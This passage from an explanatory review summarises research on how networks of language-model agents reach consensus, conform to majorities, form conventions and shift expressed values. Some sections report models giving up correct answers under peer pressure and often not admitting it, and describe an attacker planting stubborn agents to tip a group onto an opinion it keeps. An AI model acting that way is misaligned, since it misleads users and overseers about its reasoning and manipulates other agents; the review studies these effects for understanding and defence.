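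How quickly disagreement shrinks depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, whose magnitude lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the network has few connections or if agents mostly stick to their own opinions. Disagreement halves about every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, which is one round when λ₂ is 0.5 and between six and seven when it is 0.9.

### Where networks of models settle

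*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) compared this theory with real models in 764 experiments. In each, 20 agents discussed a subject such as Bitcoin, euthanasia or veganism for 80 rounds. The agents were mostly copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the researchers told each one to start out in favour, against or neutral. A separate model then scored how favourable each message was to the subject.

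The agents usually moved towards agreement, and at the speed λ₂ predicts. But DeGroot's formula predicted the final opinion (for, neutral or against) correctly only 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. The subject mattered more than the starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it. Discussions of veganism drifted in its favour.

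Yazici and colleagues suggest that these biases come from training. If so, the agents ended up agreeing partly because they shared the same training, as well as because they influenced one another. Their starting opinions came from instructions, and as the effect of those instructions faded, the model's own leaning remained. The debates had no right answers, so they don't show whether this leaning improves accuracy. The prompts also encouraged averaging by specifying how much weight agents should give their own earlier opinions. When the prompts omitted these weights, the final disagreement was about twice as large.

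In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) asked eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, to estimate how likely claims were to be true. The claims included 15 true ones, 15 popular falsehoods (such as that goldfish have a three-second memory) and 15 unsettled ones. Each model saw a chat history in which it appeared to have given an estimate, followed by a peer's estimate. Dhayalkar then calculated the model's new estimate from the probabilities it gave to each possible two-digit answer. The experiment produced 73,080 measurements, including controls without a peer.

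In DeGroot's model, an agent's new credence must lie between its old one and its peer's. Depending on the AI model, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside that range, as when an agent at 50% hears a peer at 65% and moves to 80%. The AI models also changed their credence when they heard from no peer, so some of these updates may be a return to their usual view. Between 4% and 38% of updates fell outside the range and also went against this drift.

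Dhayalkar also ran discussions among groups of twelve agents. After discussing false claims, the agents' average credence in them was 0.73 in groups of Qwen2.5-7B, 0.79 in groups of Gemma 3 4B, and 0.14 in groups of Llama 3.1 8B. Changing who could talk to whom moved the result for a given model by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. These groups discussed only two of the false claims, so the averages could change considerably with other examples.

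To study larger groups, Dhayalkar turned the measurements into an update rule and simulated 10,000 agents following it. Groups based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. For the two smallest models, both Qwen, credence rose about as much on false claims as on true ones, which suggests that they agreed with whatever they discussed. How connected the agents were explained almost none of the differences in final average credence.

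Yazici and colleagues found that the network affects how fast agents agree. Dhayalkar's result is consistent with this because it concerns the agents' final credences. Wording affected those credences more than the network did. With the same network and starting credences, changing neutral messages to assertive, hedged or wordier ones shifted the final average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model. Much larger models may behave differently.

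The choice of model also mattered in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026), which ran a simulation called CoevolveSim 2,560 times. Networks of 48 agents judged statements about which drugs treat which conditions. Each agent gave a first answer, then saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and answered again over ten rounds.

Savcisens and colleagues reported that giving copies of one model different roles, such as physician or mathematician, changed how individual agents revised their answers but barely affected how much the group agreed. Replacing some copies with models fine-tuned on fields such as medicine or chemistry had a much larger effect, more than doubling the change in agreement in the first version of the study, which had 1,280 runs. Some agents in the mixed groups also had persistently more influence on their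 neighbours than others. The study measured agreement as the share of agents with the most common answer, so a group could score highly while being wrong.

The agents in CoevolveSim and in Dhayalkar's experiments exchanged positions but not arguments. The main reason to expect debate to help is that a good argument can persuade other agents to change their positions, so neither study could show this benefit.

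### How often models give up a right answer

Discussion does the most harm when an agent that would have been right changes its answer. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured how often this happens using 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after six scripted agents had all given the same wrong answer. The largest models from five series gave up an average of 23.5% of their right answers, with Llama 3.1 405B giving up 10.0% and GPT-4o 24.4%. The much smaller Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3%.

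A record of correct answers made the scripted agents more persuasive. When they had answered earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer, the five models lost 31.3% of their right answers. The loss was largest, at 47.2%, when the scripted agents had been wrong before and now gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues include this in their conformity rate, but the models were moving away from the majority, apparently because it had been wrong before.

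These rates may overstate the influence of peers, because the formula doesn't subtract answers that would have changed anyway. Llama 3 70B, for example, gave up 14.7% of its right answers when its peers were wrong, but its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 points. Some of its wrong answers must also have become right, and wrong peers are unlikely to have caused that directly.

Influence can also correct mistakes. Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% of its errors when six peers gave the right answer, and gave up 28.9% of its right answers when peers were wrong. A model may be less sure of the answers it gets wrong, and so more likely to change them, so the difference doesn't prove that the truth is more persuasive.

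Asking a model is not a reliable way to find out whether its peers swayed it. In a sample of cases where models had gone along with the group or abandoned a right answer, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

### When every agent reads the same misleading posts

An error can also begin with the evidence, before agents read one another's messages. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, showed agents sets of truthful social-media posts that suggested a rumour without establishing it. In one case, the posts mentioned 13 people in connection with a siege at a Sydney café, and agents concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts did not establish that all 13 were hostages.

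The experiment covered 1,090 rumours about six public events and 14 models. Five agents read each set of posts separately and finalised their reports before learning which claim they would judge. A majority vote still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model then read the original posts together with the five reports, and accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. Some of these rumours may have been true, but the rates measure how often the system treated a claim as established when the evidence didn't establish it.

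The five agents hadn't influenced one another. They agreed because they read the same posts and filled the same gap in the same way, so independent first reports offered little protection here. The judge had access to the evidence and to five confident explanations of what it meant. Hu and colleagues suggest that such explanations can make an unsupported link look as if someone has already checked it. Their results don't isolate that effect, since the posts alone may have been enough to persuade the judge.

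### What reduces the errors

Among the simple measures, collecting every agent's answer before any discussion has the best support. The agents' answers can then be put to a vote before discussion distorts them. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, this vote beat debate by about three points and used less computation. The recorded answers can also help reduce errors in a later discussion. When Choi and colleagues had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds of debate rose from about 73% to 76%, compared with 77% for the vote without discussion.

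Discussion can improve accuracy more if agents keep answers for being correct rather than popular. When the researchers used the answer key to lock in every correct answer, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. There is no answer key in normal use, but some tasks have a partial substitute. For instance, a team of agents writing code can keep a solution that passes its tests, even if most of them prefer another.

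Changing the prompts has mixed effects on accuracy. Du and colleagues found that prompts which made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Weng and colleagues measured the share of a model's right answers that it kept both when a previously reliable group was wrong and when a previously unreliable group was right. System prompts that encouraged independent thinking raised this share from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 70B, and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2-72B. Asking the model to double-check its answer raised Llama's share to 68.5%. But the same request made Qwen more likely to follow a previously reliable group into an error, and the share of right answers it lost this way rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. Developers would need to test such a prompt on the model they plan to use.

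They can also test for drift. Dhayalkar suggests showing a model a peer's opinion on known falsehoods and checking which way its credence moves before putting copies of it in a group. This test would have identified the two smallest Qwen models. It would have been less useful for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, whose groups ended up believing false claims even though the models' average drift on such claims was slightly downward.

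Hu and colleagues tested a monitor for misleading evidence. It checks whether each post, if accurate, would establish the claim or only make it plausible. The monitor raises an alarm when the posts strongly promote a claim but none establishes it directly. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading sets and 4.4% of ordinary reporting on the same events. When four models were given the result, their decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 points more accurate.

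Part of that gain may come from greater caution in general. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 other claims, so a model that rejected everything would have been right 66% of the time. The monitor also found no direct support in 61% of the sets built around claims that weren't rumours. It looks for a single post that proves the claim, so it can miss a conclusion that follows only from several posts together.

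## How agents follow a majority

A model that gives up a right answer when six peers disagree with it may be treating their number as evidence, since six agreeing peers might know something it doesn't. If a question has no right answer, the majority can't be better informed, so agents that still side with the majority are doing so because it is the majority.

### A choice between two meaningless options

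De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, ran this test on ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. They first posted the paper in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026. Half the agents in a group start with option k and half with option z. Software picks an agent at random, shows it which option each of the others supports, and prompts it to choose one. The answer replaces the agent's old choice, and the software picks again. The agents have no memory. The prompt includes no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing, though it does call the other agents "your friends".

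The researchers used letters instead of "yes" and "no" because models were strongly biased towards "yes", and they swapped the letters at random to cancel any smaller bias towards one letter. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4 Turbo, but two of the five wordings changed Llama 3 70B's behaviour considerably.

If *N*₊ agents support one option and *N*₋ support the other, the average opinion of a group of *N* is:

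*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) / *N*

This is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. In a group of 50 that is split 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option closely followed this formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and it measures how strongly an agent follows the more popular option. At β = 0, the agent picks each option half the time. In the group split 30 to 20, an agent picks the popular option 55% of the time if β is 0.5, 65% if it is 1.5 and 77% if it is 3. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that tend to line up with one another, so De Marzo and colleagues could use existing results from physics.

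### From a majority to unanimity

A small majority tends to grow when the chance that the next agent joins it is higher than its present share of the group. In the example, the majority has 60% of the group. If β is 0.5, each agent that chooses again picks the popular option 55% of the time, so the group drifts back towards an even split. If β is 1.5, it does so 65% of the time, so the majority grows. For small *m*, the formula gives a probability of about ½(1 + β*m*), while the majority's present share is ½(1 + *m*), so a small majority tends to grow if β is above 1 and to shrink if β is below 1.

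The growth stops when the two are equal, at an average opinion *m*\* that satisfies *m*\* = tanh(β*m*\*). For β = 1.5, this is about 0.86, so 93% of the agents hold the majority opinion. In a group of 50, three or four agents dissent at any moment, and as some return to the majority, others leave it. For β = 3, the average opinion settles near 0.995, and usually none of the 50 dissents.

Unanimity requires a higher β in a larger group. When β is well above 1, the dissenting share is close to e^(−2β), so a group of *N* has about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls to 1 when β = (ln *N*)/2. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold by finding the β at which random fluctuations are large enough to carry the group from *m*\* to full agreement.

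| Majority force β | Average opinion *m*\* | Share in the majority | Group size at which β = (ln *N*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% | about 20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% | about 55 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 99.7% | about 400 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 99.97% | about 3,000 |

Above this threshold, even large groups agree quickly. A chance imbalance at the start grows by a roughly constant factor each round, where a round is long enough for every agent to answer once on average. Once the majority is large, most of the remaining dissenters switch each time they answer, so their number shrinks by a roughly constant factor too. The time to agreement therefore grows with the logarithm of *N*, and going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds about as many rounds as going from 10 to 100.

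Below the threshold, the group agrees fully only by chance. Suppose β is 1.5 and, as a rough approximation, each agent dissents 7% of the time independently of the others. The chance that none of 50 agents dissents at a given moment is 0.93⁵⁰, or about 3%. With 500 agents it is less than one in a trillion. The expected wait for full agreement grows exponentially with group size, so in practice a large group never agrees fully, although nearly all its members may be on the same side.

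### How large a group can agree

For most of the models that De Marzo and colleagues tested, β fell as the group grew, while the value needed for unanimity rose. The two met at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried, so its limit is unknown. They also started 150 Llama agents in one group and divided any group by opinion if it failed to agree within ten rounds. The groups kept dividing until they were small enough to agree.

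Differences in how well models count long lists don't explain which ones follow a majority. The researchers tested this by giving models a sequence of letters and asking for the most frequent one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which never reached agreement in groups of 50, was right for 80% of nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, and GPT-4o for 76%. But a model that can count when asked to may not do so when asked for an opinion.

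De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits they found with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships one person can maintain, which they put at about 200. The comparison is loose because the agents had no relationships and only read a list. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

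All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently in large groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that β stayed stable or rose slightly for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. A constant β still implies a limit on group size, but the table shows that an increase in β from 3 to 4 raises that limit from about 400 agents to 3,000.

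Agents that strongly follow the majority on meaningless letters may not do so in real discussions. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) measured how far apart agents' opinions were after 20 rounds of discussion and compared this spread with a baseline for the same model. Discussion narrowed the spread by 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol, widened it by 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 5 and left it almost unchanged for Claude Opus 5.

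### Conventions formed in pairs

Agents in a large system seldom see what everyone else has chosen. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied agents that meet only in pairs, using a set-up called the naming game. Two agents chosen at random each pick a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's pick. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its recent games and uses them to guess what its next partner will say. The points reward agreement with one partner at a time, yet whole groups settled on a single word.

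Some words won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them at the start. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. It can arise because an agent with no preference before its first game may develop one once it has a history. Suppose agents begin by picking A or B equally often, but after a game in which one said A and the other said B, both pick A 60% of the time. Agents then favor A from the second game, and its lead grows as they play more. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not reveal this bias.

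Critics objected that such results can't be told apart from data leakage, in which models reproduce what they learned in training. They also called it trivial that an agent repeats a word once a rule of the game has shortened its list of words. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that they wanted to see how models behave within it. The critics' point may explain why agents reach agreement, but not why neutral agents agree on some words more often than others.

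Ashery and colleagues also found that a small committed minority, whose members keep promoting an alternative whatever the others do, could overturn an established convention. The share of the group needed to do this is called the critical mass. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which ten groups of people agreed on a name, and researchers then added bots that insisted on another. The bots made up between 15% and 35% of each group. Such experiments support a critical mass of about 25%, but Ashery and colleagues cite studies outside the laboratory with estimates from 0.3% to 40%.

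A bot that can output only one word stays committed whatever its peers say, but an agent that is merely instructed to hold a stance may not. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* assigned agents opposing stances and found that copies of GPT-4.1 stayed in two separate camps, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave up their stances under pressure from peers.

### Larger groups, more predictable outcomes

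In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how collective bias changes with the number of agents. They limited the naming game to two words and each agent's memory to its last five games, which leaves only 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they recorded how likely a model was to pick each word. Simulated agents could then pick words using these probabilities, without running the model, so the researchers could study groups of thousands.

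Groups of 24 agents could strengthen, create or reverse individual preferences. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o groups strengthened an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American". They favoured "African" over "White", although single agents were neutral, and settled on "gay" more often than "straight", although single agents leaned towards "straight". Collective bias also differed between models whose individual tendencies were nearly identical. QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups converged on "her" rather than "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

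The favoured word won more often in larger groups, and above a certain size it won every time the group agreed. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". A few chance matches can give either word a decisive lead in a small group, but in a large group chance matches in different pairs cancel out, so the result depends on how the models systematically respond to their memories.

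De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, found that large groups fail to agree. Their agents saw the whole group's choices, had no memory and got no reward for matching. Flint and colleagues' agents played a naming game with a memory and a reward for matching, and nearly all of their groups converged. The few exceptions included large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young". A developer who tests ten agents and then deploys a thousand may therefore see a different outcome than in testing, and under the naming game's rules that outcome may be the same on every run.

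### Who meets whom

The simulations above pair agents at random, but real software may route messages between agents that already have something in common. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested how this affects the naming game. Ten agents chose among ten invented labels for 200 rounds. The researchers used fairly small open models, with 1.1 to 32 billion weights, so they could measure how strongly each one favoured every label. One version of the software paired agents only if their preferences were similar.

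In groups that mixed four models and kept a memory of past games, similarity pairing ended in agreement in 21 of 126 runs. The rate was low partly because this pairing left some agents without a partner for long stretches. When Saab and Abdallah kept the same agents active but paired them at random, 31 runs ended in agreement. When they also spread the same number of meetings evenly among the agents, 78 did. But equal numbers of meetings were not enough on their own. In groups of ten Qwen2.5-32B copies, every agent had a partner in every round, yet similarity pairing produced no agreement in 126 runs, while the other pairing rules produced it in all of theirs. Agents that meet only like-minded agents can form several camps, each with its own label and no contact with the rest.

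Contact between camps didn't help agents without memory. None of their 45 runs with random pairing ended in agreement. Contact also did little for some combinations of models. In one group that included Yi, a small model from 01.AI, Yi agents and the others saw each other's differing labels about a thousand times in each direction. Yi agents adopted the label they saw in only 1.5% to 3.0% of cases, and the other models adopted Yi's in 0.4% to 5.7%. Groups made up only of Yi agents agreed easily, so the low rate of adoption between different models, rather than a lack of exposure, prevented agreement in the mixed group.

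Some groups reached agreement and then lost it. In 72 runs with each model, groups of Qwen2.5-14B and groups of Qwen2.5-32B always became unanimous at some point. The 14B groups later lost that agreement in every run, and only 31 runs ended in agreement. The 32B groups lost it in three runs but ended in agreement in all 72. One difference between the models is that the 14B model often followed its latest partner instead of the majority it had seen. When an agent's memory held two records of one label and one of another, and the single record came last, the 14B model's top choice was that record's label in 91.6% of tests, compared with 25.0% for the 32B model.

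Saab and Abdallah then replaced the labels with answers to 100 hard exam questions and had six copies of Qwen2.5-7B exchange answers without giving reasons. Under random pairing, the group agreed on the right answer in 13.8% of runs and on a wrong one in 27.8%. Under similarity pairing, the figures were 8.0% and 18.0%. The greater contact under random pairing produced more agreement on both right and wrong answers, but final accuracy was about 33% with either method.

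### Claims that need several endorsements

Unlike a label in the naming game, a factual claim can seem implausible to an agent before it learns what its peers think. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, gave two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. The prompt stated how many of the agent's ten peers had accepted the claim and added that the rest had not yet given a view. They then calculated the probability that the model would answer "adopt" rather than "decline".

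The probability that an agent accepted a claim followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed low for the first few endorsements, rose steeply and then levelled off. For Mistral, it reached 50% at about two endorsements for a plausible temperature, five for a borderline one and ten for an implausible one. Qwen needed three endorsements from experts to accept a plausible claim, but more than nine from peers described as unreliable. An agent told to be credulous accepted claims after a single endorsement, while an agent told to be highly sceptical never accepted a claim.

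Banerjee and Moghaddas next put 30 agents on a network, where each saw only its neighbours. When conditions were close to the tipping point, a claim reached on average 67% of Qwen agents in a clustered network, where an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of one another, and 43% in a random network with equally many links. An agent that needs several endorsements is more likely to get them inside a cluster. This is compatible with Saab and Abdallah's result, because their agents began with rival labels and closed circles protected each label from the others, whereas the Boston claim spread among agents that held no rival claim.

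The researchers added permanent believers to a group until all the other agents adopted a claim, then gradually removed the permanent believers. The other agents all kept believing the claim even after none of these were left. Starting a consensus took more permanent believers than keeping it, and the difference was largest for implausible claims. In a fully convinced group, each agent saw ten out of ten peers believing the claim, which was enough to sustain even an implausible one.

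Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. Their simulation supports this only for cases where support for the claim is withdrawn, because the agents never received evidence against it. Such evidence, for example a thermometer reading the next day, might have changed their answers. The main experiments also used a system prompt telling agents to lean towards accepting a claim if enough trusted peers did, unless it was clearly false, so some of the S-shape may come from that instruction.

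### People and agents in one group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed people and agents in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, made of geometric pieces, then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar they were. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that reads images as well as text. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity between all descriptions in the last round.

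Consensus rose, fell and then recovered as the number of agents increased. Groups of people alone scored 0.695. Compared with that, the score was 8.0% higher with three agents, 23.1% lower with eight and 14.5% lower with twelve. With eighteen agents, it was 0.725. With three agents, the agents appeared to move towards the people's way of describing the shape, but three agents are too few to establish this. With eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents' initial descriptions significantly more than agents moved towards the people's.

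Exposure alone can't account for that difference. In a group with eight agents, a person met an agent in about 35% of rounds and an agent met a person in about 70%, yet the agents moved less. Chen and colleagues give two reasons: the agents began with similar descriptions because they shared a model, and they changed their descriptions less from round to round. When the researchers replaced the eight agents with copies of a weaker model whose descriptions were less stable, consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725, and the agents had less influence on its content.

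Models are more responsive than people in some settings. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of models with groups of people on a card-selection task, and the models' revisions followed their peers more closely than people's did. In the mixed groups that described a shape, an agent had less to conform to because other agents in its group already described the shape much as it did.

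The share of agents also changed what the group agreed on. With three agents, the final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with eighteen they used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The descriptions compared the shape less to things in the real world, and their average score for this fell from 0.80 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

After the game, people said they were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took to be AI, except in groups with eighteen agents, where they said they were more willing. People in those groups also agreed less with the final description than people in groups with three agents. The groups with eighteen agents had only six people each, and the study used one model family and a single shape, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the results suggest that people can go along with a convention they don't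 much like once it is usual around them.

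## How values shift when models discuss them

If agents settle on a position about immigration, or start to cheat their trading partners, it matters more to outsiders than whether they call an abstract shape a rabbit or a triangle. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) point out in *ValueFlow* that most tests of a model's values examine one model under a fixed prompt. Such tests can't show whether the model's answers would change after it reads other agents' views.

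### Measuring a model's values

Researchers can measure a model's values with questionnaires, moral dilemmas, or games where it can cooperate with others or exploit them. Liu and colleagues built their questionnaire from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological instrument that covers 56 values, including honesty, social power and national security. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each value and worded some so that answering "no" supported the value. A second model scored each response from 0 to 10, and the average showed how strongly the first model endorsed the value.

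When a model's score changes during a discussion, its values may not have changed. In older simulations of opinion, each agent's stance is a stored number that the program updates. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) points out that agents built on language models have no such number, and that other agents affect them only by adding text to their context. That text might give the model a reason to reconsider, or it might only set a pattern that the model continues. Either way, a copy of the model with an empty context would answer as before. Liu and colleagues therefore claim to measure only the values that agents express.

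What an agent says may also have little effect on what it does. In *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) found that users' attempts to persuade agents in the middle of web research and coding tasks had weak and inconsistent effects on how the agents did the work. Games come closer to measuring conduct, although the agents usually play only for points. But even an answer that doesn't affect an agent's own conduct can influence other agents that read it.

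### When the majority overrides a model's leaning

De Marzo, who worked on the experiment with meaningless letters in the previous section, later studied opinions with a different team. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, they tested nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 3, four Qwen models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as globalism and nationalism, or gun control and gun rights. Six pairs were trivial, such as cats and dogs. Each group had 50 copies of one model, and the procedure was much the same as with the letters.

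With letters, an agent's choice depended on the average opinion *m* and the majority force β. With opinions, it also depended on the model's own bias, *h*:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

A bias (*h*) of 0.2 towards an opinion has the same effect as raising the average opinion by 0.2 in its favour. If β is 2, an agent in an evenly split group picks the opinion it leans towards 69% of the time, and the group soon settles on that opinion. But if 90% of the group start on the other side, the agent picks its preferred opinion only 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% of agents who currently hold it, so support shrinks until about 94% of the group hold the opinion the agents lean against.

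If *h* is 0.3 instead, an agent facing the same 90% majority picks its preferred opinion 12% of the time. Support now grows, and the group eventually returns to that opinion. Physicists call a state like the first one metastable, because it can last a very long time although the system would have settled elsewhere from a neutral start. It is possible when β is above 1 and the size of the bias is below:

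√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3, so agents that conform more strongly can get stuck despite a stronger bias.

In groups of Gemma 3 27B agents, the starting split could change which opinion won between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 70% of agents started in favour of biological sex classification, some runs ended on one opinion and some on the other. When 90% did, nearly all runs ended on biological sex classification. Gemma groups always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however many agents started in favour of fossil fuels. The starting split also didn't change the outcome for Llama 3.1 8B groups on the gender pair.

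The metastable range included more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check these estimates, the researchers picked 20 random pairs per model and started groups with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The formula distinguished the groups that stayed with that opinion from those that returned to the favoured one.

The researchers call this collective misalignment, but the term covers any case in which a group ends up on the opposite side from the one it would have reached from an even start. This includes a group that leans towards cats but gets stuck on dogs. Many of the other pairs are political disputes in which neither side is obviously the safe answer.

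They also claim that each agent would behave well if tested alone, but they estimated the biases from agents that could see a list of their peers' opinions. An agent on its own may not have the same biases, since Flint and colleagues found that groups can develop preferences that single agents lack. The bias also tended to weaken as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. The results do show that agents can keep each other on one opinion even when they would usually choose the other in an evenly split group.

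The same S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompt introductions the researchers tried, but β and *h* changed enough that a pair could be metastable under one prompt and not another. The researchers didn't test groups of different models, but most pairs of models had positively correlated biases, so a mixed group might share many of the same leanings.

### Tipping a group and bringing it back

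An attacker could create the starting majority by adding stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. In one demonstration, 35 stubborn agents that supported biological sex classification joined a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group adopted that position and kept it after the stubborn agents left. On energy, the group returned to renewables once the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

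Thirty-five intruders is a large number for a group of 50, but the researchers report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a small minority that posts more than everyone else could have the same effect as a large one. An attacker could even show a single agent an invented list of peers.

The researchers' equations suggest that the shift lasts only while nobody pushes the other way, although the researchers describe it as irreversible. In the example with β at 2 and *h* at 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to push a group of 50 away from its preferred opinion. Once the group is stuck there, two or three stubborn agents on the preferred side are enough to bring it back, because the model is biased toward that side. Without any bias, a shift in either direction takes about 9 stubborn agents when β is 2 and about 21 when it is 4, so strong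 conformity makes a group both harder to shift and harder to bring back.

To measure tipping points, the researchers moved gradually from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other, then back. The group switched at different points in each direction, as the theory predicts. The researchers allowed only 50 updates between steps, about one per agent, so part of that gap may come from agents that had not had time to react. On average, though, the measured tipping points were close to the predicted ones.

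### Which values spread and which fade

Agents conform more on some values than on others. Liu and colleagues showed an agent five other agents' answers to their questionnaire, after prompting some of those five to take an extreme position on one value. They defined susceptibility as the change in the agent's score for each one-point change in its peers' average score. A susceptibility of 1 means the agent's score changes as much as the average does, and 0 means the average has no effect on it.

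Qwen3-8B's susceptibility was 0.98 for detachment, 0.59 for being successful and 0.28 for social power. It was also high for preserving one's public image and low for true friendship and self-discipline. Liu and colleagues conclude that widely shared norms are harder to influence than values that depend more on circumstances. But susceptibility was also high for being influential, which seems close to social power. One of the questions about influence is whether the agent enjoys influencing others, while one about power is whether it needs control over them. A model may have learned to reject the second wording in particular.

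Liu and colleagues tested how far a shift would travel by running eight rounds with five agents in each and altering every agent in the first round. If susceptibility were the same at each step, the last round would keep 0.98⁷, or 87%, of the original shift in detachment, but only 2% of the shift in success and almost none of the shift in social power. The results followed this pattern, with the change in detachment persisting and social power returning to its usual level within a few rounds. But the researchers had pushed detachment and success down and social power up, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from the value or the direction of the push.

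In a separate test, they altered one agent at a time to compare networks rather than values. The change affected the final answers more when the agent was central and its output could reach many others, directly or indirectly. It had less effect when the altered agent also read answers from many unaltered agents, which diluted its new position.

Average susceptibility across all 56 values ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. Models were more susceptible when the five answers supported the same position in different ways than when the answers were nearly identical. A group whose answers vary in this way may therefore be more persuasive, even if its average position is no more extreme.

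### Resistance depends on the direction

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, tested changes from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes" separately. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash which answer it had previously given to a question and what share of its ten peers had given the opposite answer, then asked for its final answer. For questions about green energy, the table gives the share of dissenting peers at which the model changed its answer half the time. The averages are calculated from the other two columns.

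| Type of question | From yes to no | From no to yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 84.9% | 63.1% | 74.0% |
| Beliefs | 68.9% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Attitudes | 62.9% | 92.5% | 77.7% |
| Opinions | 80.1% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| Intentions | 76.5% | 84.0% | 80.3% |

Psychologists often describe values as more stable than attitudes or intentions. Here, the model's answers to values questions were the hardest to change from "yes" to "no", but among the easiest to change from "no" to "yes". On average, they were slightly easier to change than its answers to attitude questions. The model appears to favour "yes" when asked whether it values green energy, so peers who say "yes" push it towards the answer it already favours. The model also has some tendency to keep whichever answer it is assigned, because in every row it took more than half of the peers to change it.

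Question wording may explain part of the difference between rows. One attitude question was, "Is your feeling toward green energy positive because of its financial benefits?" A model that supports green energy for other reasons could easily answer no. GPT-4o mini had a similar asymmetry but was much easier to sway, changing its answer when 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed.

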